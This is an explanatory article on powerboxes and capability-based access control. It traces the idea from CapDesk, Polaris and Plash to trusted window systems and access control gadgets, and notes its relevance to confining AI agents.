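# Powerboxes: granting programs and AI agents access through the user's own selection

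## Why choosing a resource can also grant access to it

A powerbox is a trusted component of a computer system that lets a user choose a resource, such as a file, and gives the requesting program access to that resource only. It usually looks like the ordinary window for opening a file, but choosing a file there both identifies it to the program and gives the program the right to use it. The program then needs no standing access to any other file, and the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission request. The idea took shape on experimental desktops in the early 2000s. Phones, browsers and desktop sandboxes have since adopted versions of it, and it is now one candidate for controlling AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

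To change one letter in a file, a text editor needs a window to draw in, the user's keystrokes and that file. On a conventional desktop it can also read every other file its user owns, because the operating system decides what a program may open by checking whose account the program runs under. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) makes the point with Solitaire, which has to draw its window, receive clicks and save a score, yet could delete any file the player can delete, or search the player's email for something to sell. The operating system's rules allow this, and *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro) locates the flaw in the rules themselves, since the system is working exactly as its designers specified.

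Much of this still holds. According to Microsoft's *Windows desktop apps and privacy*, desktop apps do not use the Windows permission prompts, and the privacy settings do not control how these apps access personal data. Microsoft's *Windows file system access and privacy* explains that the separate setting for file access does not affect programs downloaded from the internet. On the Mac, by contrast, apps have needed the user's consent since macOS 10.15 to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or a network volume. But that consent covers a whole location, while the editor's user wanted to give access to only one letter.

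### Passing names and passing open files

How much access a program needs depends, perhaps surprisingly, on how its user tells it what to work on. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro showed this with two Unix commands that copy a file. Both go to the shell, the program that reads what the user types and starts other programs accordingly. The first is

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

Here the shell passes two strings of characters to the program `cp`, which then asks the operating system to open the files with those names. The user might have typed any names at all. For `cp` to do its job on every occasion, it must therefore already be able to read and write any file that its user could name, and the least access with which it can work is access to the user's whole file system. The second command is

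`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The user types the same two names, but now the shell uses them to open the first file for reading and the second for writing. It then starts `cat` with two file descriptors, which are numbers a running program uses to refer to open files. `cat` copies from one to the other without needing the names. The only file system access it needs is to read `foo.txt` and write to `bar.txt`.

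`cat` needs less access than `cp`, but Unix gives both programs all of the user's access. `cat` would run with less only if the operating system withdrew that general access, in which case `cat` would still work and `cp` would fail. Miller and Shapiro therefore held that the systems they favored differ from ordinary ones mainly in what they remove. Unix already passes open files to individual programs, but it also lets every program open files by name with the user's permissions. Only the second practice is called access control.

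The file window on an ordinary desktop follows the same pattern as `cp`. *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay from Habitat Chronicles, describes how this works in Microsoft Word. The user picks a document, and the operating system passes its pathname to Word as a string. To open the file, Word passes a string back, but nothing requires the two strings to match. If the operating system instead opened the chosen file itself and passed Word the open file, the user would see the same window and make the same click, and Word could start with no access to files.

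### The basic terms

Designation means indicating a particular resource, by a name, a click, a drag or a reference. A program's authority is the set of effects it can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it. Permission is narrower and covers only what a program may do to a resource directly. Habitat Chronicles illustrates the difference with the Unix password file. An ordinary user has no permission to modify that file but may run the `passwd` command, which does have permission and will change that user's own entry. The user thus has authority to change their own password, but not to delete the file, because `passwd` offers no way to do so even though its permission would allow it.

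Ambient authority is access that a program has merely because it runs under a user's identity, without anyone having granted it for the specific request. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, defined it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. In their example, a program calls the Unix function `open()` with a file name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails. They compared this to a world of doors without keys, where whether a door opens depends on who is standing in front of it.

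A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. Unforgeable means that a program cannot make one for a resource it has no access to. A pathname is forgeable because any program can write any string of characters. In a given system, a capability takes the form of a handle, such as an open file descriptor or a token in a sandbox. Unix descriptors are almost capabilities in the full sense. *Capability Myths Demolished* qualifies this because programs send descriptors to one another through sockets, and an access control list (a list of the accounts that may use a resource) determines who can use a socket.

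Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one, such as a read-only handle from one that also allows writing. Under the principle of least authority, a program should have only the authority its present task needs. That authority must still be enough to complete the task, and Miller and colleagues took this to require the right amount of authority at the right time.

Excess authority is one problem with keeping names and rights apart. Hardy described another in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where billing records were also stored. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that has authority from two sources and cannot express which one it is using for which file. The mix-up could not have happened if the user had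 been required to pass a capability instead of a name.

### How a program comes to hold a reference

If holding a reference gives access, then who can get access depends on how references spread. The object-capability model gives exact rules for this. In the model, running programs, their parts and the resources they use are all objects, and one object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. Miller and colleagues listed four ways an object B can get a reference to an object C.

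1. Introduction: B and C both exist, and some object A holds references to both. A sends B a message that contains its reference to C.
2. Parenthood: B creates C, and at that moment B holds the only reference to it.
3. Endowment: A already holds a reference to C and creates B with that reference built in.
4. Initial conditions: B held the reference when the analysis began.

It follows, in their phrase, that "only connectivity begets connectivity". If each reference is drawn as an arrow, an introduction adds an arrow from B to C only where A already has arrows to both, so it can never join two unconnected parts of the graph. Parenthood and endowment link a new object to something its creator could already reach. Two groups of objects that start out separate therefore stay separate. If a single object connects two groups, its behavior determines what passes between them.

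A powerbox is such a bridge, and it performs an introduction. The powerbox is A, the program is B, and the chosen file is C. The powerbox holds references to both the program and the user's files. In the general rule A decides whether to share, but a powerbox leaves that decision to the user and carries it out. Miller and colleagues drew this parallel when they compared a user selecting a spreadsheet in an open-file window to an object passing a reference as an argument. The shell had the same role in the `cat` example, except that the user typed file names instead of clicking on them.

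Suppose a program starts with a reference to the powerbox and none to any file. It has no direct permission to access the files, but it may have authority to reach them, because a path of references runs from the program through the powerbox to everything the user owns. The references alone don't rule out access to all of it. Miller and Shapiro called a limit based only on these references an arrangement-only bound, and argued that one can calculate a tighter bound by also considering how the objects on the path behave. If the powerbox never passes on a reference that the user has not selected, the program can obtain only the files the user selects.

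This assurance depends on the powerbox being secure. A component that can give a program access to any of the user's files must itself have access to all of them, so a flaw in it exposes them all. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that a flaw in CapDesk, an early system they described, would expose its users at least as much as a flaw in any program they run exposes other people. The user still benefits, because only one component has this much access instead of dozens.

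A powerbox suits resources that vary from one task to the next, but some programs also need the same resource every time they run. An email program, for example, has to reach its mail server, and nobody would want to select the server each time. In a hypothetical email program that Miller and colleagues worked through, the user grants this connection once, by configuring it, as part of the program's endowment. They considered email the worst case among programs that ordinary people use, because even the least authority it needs is a dangerous combination.

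### The steps of a powerbox

Seaborn (2005) plainly described the mechanism in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, a message to the developers of the graphical toolkit GTK. Every powerbox follows the same four steps, with small variations.

1. The program asks for a type of resource, such as a file to read, without naming a particular one.
2. The trusted component, running separately from the program, shows the user a picker.
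3. The user selects a resource, or cancels.
4. The program receives a handle to the selected resource. After a cancellation it receives nothing.

In the *Proposal* for standard app capabilities in capOS, a recent operating system design, the call for picking a file takes only the mode of access as an argument and returns a file, so the program cannot pass it a filename. Seaborn likewise ruled out letting the program supply a default pathname, which a hurried user might accept without reading.

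The second step requires that the program be unable to control the picker. An ordinary file picker is often part of the program that displays it, or of a library loaded into that program, so a hostile program could make the selection itself. Seaborn therefore put the picker in a separate process with a trusted path to the user, a channel where programs cannot alter what the user sees or fake what the user enters. capOS also requires that the requesting app be unable to read through the picker, since a list of filenames can be sensitive.

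The grant that the program receives in the fourth step has a scope, a set of permitted operations and a duration. The scope is the selected item, which may be one file, several files or a directory. Attenuation determines the permitted operations. The duration can be limited because capabilities can be revoked, although critics long maintained that they could not. *Capability Myths Demolished* describes a way to do this that dates from 1974. The grantor creates a forwarder, an object that relays messages to the resource, and gives out a reference to it while keeping the means to switch it off. A powerbox can return such a reference as the program's handle. Switching off the forwarder ends access for the program and for any other program to which it has passed the handle.

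In Seaborn's example, someone downloads a spreadsheet and opens it in Gnumeric, a spreadsheet program written in C, and the file exploits a memory error to take control of the program. If Gnumeric has the user's full authority, the attacker's code can read the directory where the user keeps login keys and send the keys away. Under a powerbox, the code can still write to the spreadsheet it came in and open a picker, but it can't get the keys unless the user goes to that directory and selects them. Seaborn asked why anyone would do that for a spreadsheet program that had opened a picker unexpectedly. He was guessing about users and offered no test, but the attacker is plainly worse off than with the user's full authority.

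The selected file remains at risk. A program with write access to a document can ruin it, and a program that also has a network connection can send the contents anywhere. The claim in Habitat Chronicles that Word would leak nothing depends on the assumption that Word also has no network access.

### Permission lists and "Allow?" prompts

One of two more familiar ways to limit a program is a list of permissions, fixed when the user installs or starts it. Miller and colleagues objected that nobody can know at that point what authority the program will need, because its needs change as it runs. The text editor's user will open some letter next month, perhaps one that does not exist yet, so a list written today must either include all documents or leave the editor useless. The user and the system can tell how much authority is enough only when the user asks to open a file, and by then the user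 is already selecting it.

The other method is to ask the user when the program requests access. The question then comes at the right time, and it can cover as little as a single file. The usual complaint is that people stop reading the prompts. Seaborn thought that prompts train users to press "OK" every time. Habitat Chronicles describes the same reflex and adds that users have no way to judge many of the operations, because they are internal to the program. Both are practitioners' reports, not measurements. Prompts would have another problem even if every user read every one. The program names the resource and the user only answers yes or no, so the system cannot tell whether the request began with something the user wanted or something the program's author wanted. In a picker, the user names the resource, so a careless click gives away whichever file was under the pointer instead of the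 one the program asked for.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) describes user consent and user intent as the two controls on which macOS privacy rests. Camera access depends on consent, so when an app requests the camera, macOS prompts the user to allow or deny it. Selecting a file in a picker is evidence of intent, because the user has already chosen the file and what should happen to it.

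Microsoft announced in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) that Windows would gradually introduce prompts like those on smartphones for apps that try to reach files, the camera or the microphone. Huculak (2026) reported in *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* that by late October a test version had per-app controls for camera, microphone and location. A prompt works reasonably well for a camera, because there is usually only one and the user has nothing to choose between. But a user has thousands of files and normally picks the one to open anyway, which already shows that the program may have it, so a prompt asks for a second, redundant decision. Picking a file can replace the prompt only if the user really made the choice, because a program that could imitate the file picker or misdirect the user's click could take files without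 asking.

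## The first powerboxes: CapDesk, Polaris and Plash, 2002 to 2006

Programmers built three working powerboxes between 2002 and 2006. Those that tried to keep more existing software worked in more awkward ways. CapDesk was a new desktop that could confine only programs written in a new language. Polaris let people keep Windows XP and their existing programs, and changed only how those programs started. Plash did something similar on Linux, beginning with the command line.

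### CapDesk

CapDesk came out of the project that developed E, a programming language in which every object reference is a capability. According to *Object capabilities and their benefits for web* (Koppmann, 2021), E began as a set of extensions to Java. Unlike C, Java already stops a program from turning a number into a reference. But Java has static variables that objects throughout a program can share and change, so two objects can affect each other even if neither holds a reference to the other. E's designers removed these variables.

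The user starts CapDesk like any other program, so CapDesk has all of the user's authority. It divides that authority among the programs it launches, which Miller and colleagues called caplets. Caplets are applications written in E to run under CapDesk. A caplet starts with almost no authority and gains more from an installation endowment and from the user's selections.

An installation endowment is the authority a program receives automatically every time it starts. The caplet and CapDesk negotiate it once, when the user installs the caplet. It covers things like the files a program needs to run, or an email program's mail server. Unlike an ordinary permission list, it leaves out the user's documents. It can be short because it only has to cover what stays the same between sessions. The user still decides on it before ever using the program, and a caplet that requested and received too much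 at installation would keep the excess permanently.

CapDesk gives a caplet permission to open a file when the user double-clicks the file, chooses it in an open-file dialog or drags it onto the caplet. People already did all three on ordinary desktops, so they had nothing new to learn. CapDesk largely followed principles for secure interfaces that the designer Ka-Ping Yee was working out at the time.

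The component that managed the caplets was called the PowerBox, a name now used for all such components. It kept track of each caplet's endowment and put requests for further authority to the user while the caplet ran. Koppmann stresses that it contained little code, so the builders could audit it closely. The rest of the system was larger but mattered less because it lacked the authority to do damage. According to Miller and colleagues, however, the user depends on all of CapDesk, the operating system's kernel and the administrator accounts. They also include every ordinary program that still runs outside CapDesk, because any one of those could take over the user's account and CapDesk with it.

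A caplet can also divide its authority among its parts. CapDesk gives all of the caplet's authority to a small startup module, which should do little except load the other parts and give each one the access it needs. A library for encrypting mail, for instance, does not need access to the address book. An ordinary program like Excel cannot divide its authority this way, since all of its parts, including the macros in a spreadsheet, share all of the program's access.

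### The DarpaBrowser and its review

A web browser is a hard test of this kind of division because it passes pages from strangers to a renderer, the part that turns a page's code into what the user sees. The DarpaBrowser project aimed to build a browser that would not harm its user even if the renderer was malicious. It combined CapDesk and the PowerBox with CapBrowser, a browser that could use different plug-in renderers.

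To test the result, the project's members wrote a hostile renderer that tried to get at the user's data. Koppmann reports that it reached valuable data in an unconfined version of CapBrowser but failed to escape from the confined one, which shows that the confinement stopped a working attack. The same people had built the defenses, though, so the test covered only escape routes they had thought of.

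If they had missed a way for a program to escape confinement, it was most likely through Java. E ran on top of Java and used its libraries, whose designers did not have capabilities in mind. In Java, any code can create a `File` object from a pathname and open the file, which is the kind of ambient authority E was meant to remove. Much of the project therefore went into what its members called taming, which meant reviewing the Java libraries and blocking every call that gave the caller access it did not already hold. One overlooked call could undo the confinement. Miller and colleagues claimed only that taming gave them "some confidence, under some circumstances". The E project later added support for SWT, IBM's toolkit for drawing windows and buttons, because it was simple enough to tame, unlike Java's own Swing toolkit.

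DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored a security review of the design. David Wagner and Dean Tribble carried it out in 2002 on the release of E that included CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser. In their conclusion, reproduced on the E project's website, ERights, they described a browser of this kind as a problem "at or beyond the state of the art in security" that seemed to require new technology. They judged that E made it easier to build boundaries between mutually untrusted pieces of software, and that the experiment seemed a real success in this respect. They added that many questions remained open and that they hoped the approach would get further attention.

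The review favored the research direction but fell well short of certifying that CapDesk had no holes. Tribble also had ties to the work, since ERights lists a parser for E that he wrote and a paper on the language that he wrote with Miller. Three years after the review, Miller and colleagues still described the DarpaBrowser as a proof of concept and not yet a practical browser. But its users could download a caplet from a web page and run it at once, which ordinary browsers of the time could not do safely, because the caplet got only the authority that the user went on to give it.

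### Polaris: the same idea for existing Windows programs

CapDesk could not help people who needed Word and Excel, because nobody was going to rewrite those programs in E. A small group at Hewlett-Packard Labs, which included Miller and Yee, tried to confine the existing programs instead. *Polaris* (Stiegler, Karp and colleagues, 2006) described the result, a package for Windows XP that did not alter Windows or the applications. The package borrowed CapDesk's installation endowment, its PowerBox, and its rule that selecting a file also grants access to it.

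Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, which would let people do everyday work without administrator rights. Stiegler and colleagues thought this protected the wrong things. It would keep malicious programs away from system files, but a program running with an ordinary user's rights could still reach the user's own data, which identity thieves want and ransomware encrypts to extort money.

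Polaris relied on Windows XP's existing separation between user accounts, which keeps one person's programs out of another person's files. It created a new account for each program and gave that account very few permissions. Setting up an application this way was called "polarizing" it, and each configured copy was called a "pet". To make a pet, the user chose a name for it and, optionally, the types of file it should open. The pet's endowment let it use its own program file, shared libraries, fonts and a place for temporary files.

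One application could have several pets. A user might set up one copy of a browser for the company's internal network and another for the internet. The first could safely remember passwords, because a hostile website visited with the second would run in a different account.

When the user double-clicks a spreadsheet that belongs to a pet, Polaris goes through these steps.

1. It copies the spreadsheet into a folder that the pet's account can use.
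2. It starts a synchronizer, a process that keeps the copy and the original the same.
3. It starts Excel in the pet's account, using a Windows function for running a program under a different account.

The user may then want a second file and click "Open" inside Excel. Excel calls up the usual Windows dialog, which would run with the pet's few permissions. Polaris detects that dialog and replaces it with one from the PowerBox, a separate process with access to all of the user's files. Once the user picks a file, Polaris makes it available to Excel without a further prompt.

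If the spreadsheet contains a macro virus, the virus has the permissions of the pet's account, so it can ruin the open spreadsheet. It can't search the user's other documents for secrets or put a program in the startup folder, where it would run at every login. It can change Windows registry settings, but only in the pet's section, and polarizing the application again erases those changes. Miller and colleagues reported that Polaris users regularly left macros on, against the security advice of the time.

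A virus could still try to trick the user, for example by making Excel open a file dialog on top of a Word window, so that the user picks a file for Word and Excel receives it. Polaris therefore put the pet's name in the title bar of every window the pet opened, including dialogs. This helps only users who look at the title bar, and Stiegler and colleagues did not report testing whether people did.

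Users could also bypass the protection at any time. Right-clicking a file offered both "OpenSafe", which used the pet, and "Open", which ran the standard application with all of the user's permissions. This let people keep working when Polaris failed, but a user in a hurry could also give a virus all of those permissions.

### Why Polaris copied files

Polaris copied the chosen file for the pet and kept the two versions in step. It could instead have added the pet's account to the file's Windows access control list and let Excel edit the original. Stiegler and colleagues rejected this on practical grounds. Word and many other programs create temporary files in the same folder as the document, and they fail if they can't. To work on the original, the pet would have needed permission to write to the whole folder, and a virus could have used that permission on everything else there. Many documents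 were also on network drives, where the user often had no right to change the list.

Copying the file also made access easier to end. A permission in an access control list stays until something removes it, so if the computer crashed while the user was editing, the pet's entry would remain and Polaris would have to find and remove it later. With a copy, the pet never has permission to touch the original. It still has authority to change the original, because the synchronizer has permission and carries the pet's changes across, but that authority ends as soon as the synchronizer stops. The synchronizer thus does the job of a forwarder, which capability designers had long used to make access revocable.

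On a system built around capabilities, the PowerBox would only have to open the file and pass the open file to the program, much as the Unix shell does for `cat`. But Windows programs take a pathname, as `cp` does, and rely on a normal folder around the file. So Polaris built the program its own small file system containing the chosen file.

The drawback is that the program works on a copy instead of the real file. While the pet runs, the original is only as current as the synchronizer's last update. If a virus garbles the copy, the synchronizer transfers the damage to the original.

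### The pilot

From June 2005, 15 people at HP Labs and 10 at other HP sites used an early version of Polaris. People at George Mason University's School of Public Policy and a US Navy site in Monterey also tested it. A second version followed in June 2006, with four new users at HP Labs and plans for 10 to 20 more.

Stiegler and colleagues reported that most of these people were hardly aware of Polaris. One executive used it for several days without problems before the team told him they had installed it. Viruses ran in several users' polarized applications, but the only damage users reported was inside the pet's account. People who consistently browsed with a polarized browser found little or no spyware on their computers.

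The story of the executive is useful evidence that the powerbox dialog was not noticeably harder to use than the normal one, since someone who had no idea it was there would probably have complained if it were. The pilot is much weaker evidence that Polaris made people safer. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much spyware the same people would have picked up without Polaris. The team did not publish infection counts or say how often users chose "Open" over "OpenSafe". Many of the users worked in the same laboratory as the developers. The group was also too small to reveal any but common problems. Even if none of the 25 HP users had come to serious harm, a true rate as high as about one user in nine would still have been compatible with that result at the usual 95 percent level.

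The viruses in the pilot were also ordinary ones, presumably written by people who had never heard of Polaris. An attacker who knew about Polaris would have found a way out of the first version, because Windows XP let any program send messages, such as simulated clicks and keystrokes, to any window, including windows belonging to other accounts. Some of these messages could make the receiving program run commands with that program's greater permissions. A hostile pet could in principle have used such messages to operate the PowerBox dialog and select files without the user.

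Stiegler and colleagues called this the GUI hole and considered closing it the most important improvement in the 2006 version. They used a Windows feature that blocks such messages, but it exposed bugs in Windows. Users could cut and paste pictures but not text, so the team had to write workarounds. Others had questioned the isolation well before then. A comment on security writer Adam Shostack's blog post *Cool Tech At RSA* points to a December 2004 mailing-list discussion of attacks on it, and suggests that other Windows mechanisms might stop them.

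### What Polaris could not do

Some programs did not work under Polaris. It was incompatible with Direct3D, the Windows system for three-dimensional graphics, which ruled out many games. The encryption program PGP would not run, and some operations of Cygwin, which provides Unix commands on Windows, changed access control lists in ways that conflicted with Polaris. These failures came from applying a new rule to old software, and a different operating system might have avoided them.

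Linked files are harder to handle because the user doesn't select them. A spreadsheet can take figures from a second spreadsheet, but a user who double-clicks the first has selected only that file, so Excel gets no access to the second and the figures do not update. If Polaris automatically granted access to every linked file, whoever wrote the spreadsheet would decide which other files Excel could open, and that person might be a stranger who had linked to a file full of passwords. Stiegler and colleagues believed they needed to find a natural action by which the user could select the linked files too. They wrote that they had solutions, but the 2006 version did not include them, and designers of later desktop sandboxes had to deal with the problem again.

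The most serious gap in Polaris was that it put no limit on a pet's network connections, so a virus in a document could send the contents to a competitor. The team thought a custom firewall might help, but the user's selection would give it little guidance, because picking a file shows which program should read it but not where the contents may go afterwards. It is reasonable to cut a word processor off from the network altogether, but a browser or an email program needs its connection, and so do most of the AI agents that people now give their documents to.

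### Plash and the Linux desktop

Mark Seaborn had already built a command-line tool, Plash (the Principle of Least Authority Shell), when he explained to the GTK developers how a powerbox would work on Linux. Plash looks much like bash, the usual Linux shell, but the filenames a user types after a command also give the program access to those files. When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, Plash gives `cp` access to those two files, and `cp` can run without access to the rest. This makes `cp` about as safe as `cat`, with no extra typing.

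Typed filenames are of little help with a graphical program, which may run all day and open dozens of files. Seaborn's approach needed a file picker for these programs. Many Linux programs get their file dialogs from the same component, `GtkFileChooserDialog`, in the shared library GTK. Replacing that component would give all of them a powerbox without changing their code. According to its project page on OSDN (2005), a free software hosting site, a patch called Powerbox-for-Gtk did this, so the user saw a powerbox whenever a program opened a GTK file chooser.

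The first version, in December 2005, used a Linux feature called `LD_PRELOAD`, which loads a chosen library into a program before the others so that its functions replace theirs. The library directs well-behaved programs to request files through the powerbox. A hostile program could tamper with the library or ignore it, because it runs inside the program. But bypassing the powerbox wouldn't give the program access to the user's files, because Plash runs it in a restricted environment where it can't open them on its own.

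Polaris had to wait for a Windows dialog to appear and then swap it for another, while the GTK patch replaced the dialog at the point where programs call it. Both depend on programs using the standard dialog. Neither helps an application that draws its own file window, and in a restricted environment that window would show hardly any of the user's files. The developers had tried the first release with only a couple of programs, too few to show how common such applications were on Linux.

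### What became of the projects

Shostack saw Polaris at HP's stand at RSA, a trade conference on computer security. He thought it looked like a winner and hoped HP would find a way to sell it. In 2006 Stiegler and colleagues wrote that HP had no plans to turn it into a product. Plash was not widely used either. The programmer Thomas Leonard wanted a sandbox for Zero Install, a system for installing software from the web. He would have preferred a tool like Plash that could confine any program, but he found such tools hard to deploy and not widely available, so he went back to E.

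Zero Install's *ebox* was a proof of concept from around 2010. It came with a text editor that could open only files the user selected in a dialog or named on the command line. As in Polaris, every window showed a name that the user had given the program. Unlike Polaris, ebox also controlled network access. The editor had none, so it could not send the files it opened to anyone. A small chat program that came with ebox had to ask the user for network access the first time it ran. It could then store the permission in its own folder and reuse it the next time it started. Programs could store access to files in the same way, although the editor did not. A selection could therefore outlast the session, which is convenient for a list of recent documents but also means that a program may keep access to a file for years after the user picked it once.

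Leonard challenged people to break out and read or change an ordinary text file in his home directory. He promised to install any program they sent him, accept its signing keys and use it for a while on test files. The challenge has been open since August 2010 and the table of winners is empty, but we can't conclude much from that without knowing how many people tried.

Like CapDesk, the sandbox could run only programs written in E, and these started slowly because they ran on Java. Leonard wrote that it would have to work with a general sandbox such as Plash to be useful.

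## Making sure the click is the user's own: research from 2002 to 2016

A powerbox treats a click as proof that the user wants a program to have a file, so it fails if a hostile program can produce the click itself. This was possible in principle under the first version of Polaris. A program can also trick the user into clicking by changing what the user sees, so that someone who means to close an advertisement turns on the camera. Between 2002 and 2016, several research groups tried to prevent both attacks and extended the powerbox idea from files to cameras, clipboards and location.

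### Designation and admonition

In 2002, Ka-Ping Yee published the principles that CapDesk had largely followed. Two years later, in *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004), he named the idea behind them security by designation and contrasted it with security by admonition. Both are ways for a trusted component, such as an operating system, to limit a program. Under security by admonition, a fixed policy allows the program everything it might ever need, and the system warns the user when the program tries something that looks dangerous. But the system has no information about what the user wants at that moment, so its warnings are guesses. It will interrupt people over things they have just asked for and miss some things they would have refused. Under security by designation, the program starts with very little access. When the user tells it what to do, the same action gives it the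 access it needs.

People already rely on designation without noticing. Someone who attaches a file to an email doesn't have to separately give the recipient permission to read it.

Yee also gave designers a procedure for when they are tempted to ask the user whether an action is acceptable. They should trace the action back to how the user originally specified it. If it began with something the user did on the screen, they should move that part of the interface out of the program and into the trusted component, which can then pass on the access together with the command. For files, this leads to a powerbox. Yee applied the same procedure to email. Users pick recipients from an address book, so the operating system could run the address book and return a mail handle, which lets its holder send mail to one address. Programs could then send mail without general network access, and a worm could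 not mail itself to new victims.

Some programs don't fit this pattern. A search tool, for example, needs access to the whole disk, and Yee suggested that users grant this by installing such tools in a special folder. He also thought warnings were still necessary where users are likely to grant something harmful by mistake, or where the system's controls are too coarse to allow what users want without also allowing what they don't.

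Moving a dialog into a trusted component achieves little if a hostile program can press the dialog's buttons or cover its labels. The component also needs a trusted path to the user, which the window system has to provide.

### The EROS window system

Most window systems of the time let programs interfere with one another freely. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) traced this to the Xerox Alto, an early personal computer whose designers assumed programs could be trusted. In X11, the usual window system on Unix, a program can request the clipboard's contents at any time. The display server, which draws the screen and distributes input, has no way to check whether the user did anything to authorize the request.

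Shapiro and colleagues wrote a new display server for EROS, an operating system based on capabilities. The server lets data pass from one program to another only if it can trace the transfer to a user action that authorized it. Keyboard pastes are easy to trace because the server receives every keystroke first and can recognize Ctrl-V. Clicks on a paste button are harder because the program draws the button and the server receives only pixels. The team considered drawing all menus in the server but thought this would complicate the server and restrict designers. Instead, a program marks its paste button by laying an invisible window over it. When the mouse moves over that area, the server shows a special cursor, and a click there authorizes a paste. The cursor must be visible for a minimum time before the click, so that a program can't move the area under the mouse just as the user clicks.

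The team also analyzed which forged windows would help an attacker. A program can draw a perfect copy of the "Save As" dialog, but the copy gives it no access, because only the real dialog holds a capability to the user's files. A forged window does help if the user types a secret into it, which in the team's analysis left password prompts, logins and passphrase prompts for cryptographic keys. While a genuine window of this kind is active, the server tints all other windows red and marks its own reserved strip at the bottom of the screen.

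The display server had fewer than 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth as many as earlier trusted window systems, so outsiders could realistically check it. However, a hostile program could still exhaust the server's memory by opening windows. In a usability test, one author's four-year-old son drew a picture with it, and the team called the result inconclusive.

A more serious weakness was that the program still drew the button. A hostile program could label a copy button "Paste", and only the cursor would show what the button really did. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people would notice, as part of an online study with 139 participants. Text on the cursor correctly described what each button did, but some of the buttons had false labels. Sixty-one percent of participants reported not noticing the cursor text. Only 44 percent of those who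 noticed it, or about one in six of all participants, saw that it contradicted the buttons. The attack succeeded in 87 percent of the trials. About half of the participants had read about the cursor text in the instructions, but this made no significant difference.

Because few people will catch a false button by looking at the cursor, the system has to draw the button too. Roesner and colleagues designed a way to do this.

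### Access control gadgets

At the time, Android showed users a list of permissions when they installed a program, and iOS prompted them the first time a program requested a resource. Roesner and colleagues, from the University of Washington and Microsoft, wanted to replace both with actions that people already take inside their programs. Their design goes well beyond files to cover devices such as the camera and microphone, the clipboard and contact list, functions such as wiping the phone, and content that other programs store. Every program still gets processor time, disk space and network access without needing the user's permission.

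Each type of resource has a resource monitor, a privileged program and the only one that can operate that resource. The monitor supplies access control gadgets, which are buttons or fields that other programs can place in their windows but cannot draw or alter. Phones now ship with a few such buttons, drawn by the system. The system takes a photo in these steps.

1. A program asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to embed a camera gadget at a certain place in its window.
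2. The kernel assigns that part of the window to the camera's resource monitor, which draws the button.
3. The user clicks the button, and the kernel reports the click to the monitor along with an identifier for the program.
4. The monitor takes a picture, and the kernel delivers it to the program.

When the user presses the camera button, the program receives one photo and never controls the camera. No prompt appears, because the user would have pressed a camera button anyway. The click shows what the user wants done and when, although the user isn't choosing between resources as in a file picker.

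The kernel must make sure the user has seen the gadget before clicking on it. The surrounding program cannot change the gadget's pixels. The gadget must be opaque and fully visible, and the kernel greys it out and disables it as soon as anything covers part of it. Otherwise a program could swap the labels on a pair of copy and paste buttons by laying its own over them. The gadget also becomes active only after it has been visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and moving it disables it for a while. Without this delay, a program could make a gadget appear under the pointer just as the user was about to click something else. Security researchers call both tricks clickjacking. Roesner and colleagues based the delay on published work about how quickly people react, and assumed it would not bother users.

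The click must come from the user. The kernel delivers input from the mouse, keyboard or touchscreen only to the program that the user is working in, and no program can generate input for another. The kernel also draws the pointer while it is over a gadget. These rules have no exception for software that operates the screen at the user's request, as some AI agents now do. Fake gadgets matter less because clicking one gives the program no access, as with fake "Save As" dialogs in EROS.

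Programmers like to design their own buttons. One might label a location button "search nearby" and another "check in here". Roesner and colleagues considered forbidding all changes, offering a fixed choice of colors and sizes, or accepting any design that passed a review like an app store's. They ruled out free design without a review because a program could then disguise a gadget that shares the user's location as one that doesn't.

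Some people prefer the keyboard to buttons, so the kernel also watches for inputs that grant access, such as Ctrl-V or a drag and drop. A resource monitor could register a spoken command like "Take a picture" in the same way.

### Programs inside other programs

Another company's advertisement on a newspaper's web page could embed a location gadget and imitate the newspaper's style. A reader who pressed the gadget would think they were giving their location to the newspaper. The kernel therefore applies a rule to decide whether a program X may embed a gadget G.

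- If X is the outermost program, it may embed G.
- If X is inside another program, it may embed G only if that program allows it to and may itself embed G.

The kernel repeats the check for each surrounding program until it reaches the outermost one, and any refusal disables the gadget. Programs give this permission separately for each resource. For example, a newspaper could let an embedded map use location gadgets but not camera gadgets. If the reader clicked the map's location gadget, only the map would get the location. By default, only the outermost program may embed gadgets, because Roesner and colleagues assumed that users are more aware of that program than of those inside it.

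### How long access lasts

The design has four durations for a grant. One-time access covers a single act such as taking a photo. The resource monitor delivers the photo at once instead of letting the program use the camera, because the program could otherwise wait until the camera was pointing at something else. Session access covers an activity such as recording a video. The user starts and stops it with the record button, and it also ends when the program closes. In both cases, the user's ordinary actions are enough to determine how long access should last.

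Scheduled access happens while the user is doing something else. A program might send a text message about the rent every month or back up files every 12 hours. Roesner and colleagues proposed a gadget where the user would enter the schedule, so that the system could restrict the program to those times. Permanent access is for programs that respond to events that can't be scheduled. The team suggested extra confirmation prompts and longer app store reviews to discourage programmers from requesting it unnecessarily. Users can revoke access in a control panel, perhaps opened with a reserved key combination such as Ctrl-Alt-Del.

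A later study, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, makes a similar distinction. It recommends separate authorization for background access, but suggests that separate dialogs may be unnecessary for resources that apps mostly use while the user is interacting with them.

Some tasks, such as taking a photo tagged with its location, need two resources. A combined gadget grants both with one click. The system offers only a fixed set of combinations, because otherwise a program that needed just the camera could embed a button that granted everything.

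### A picker that never receives the file

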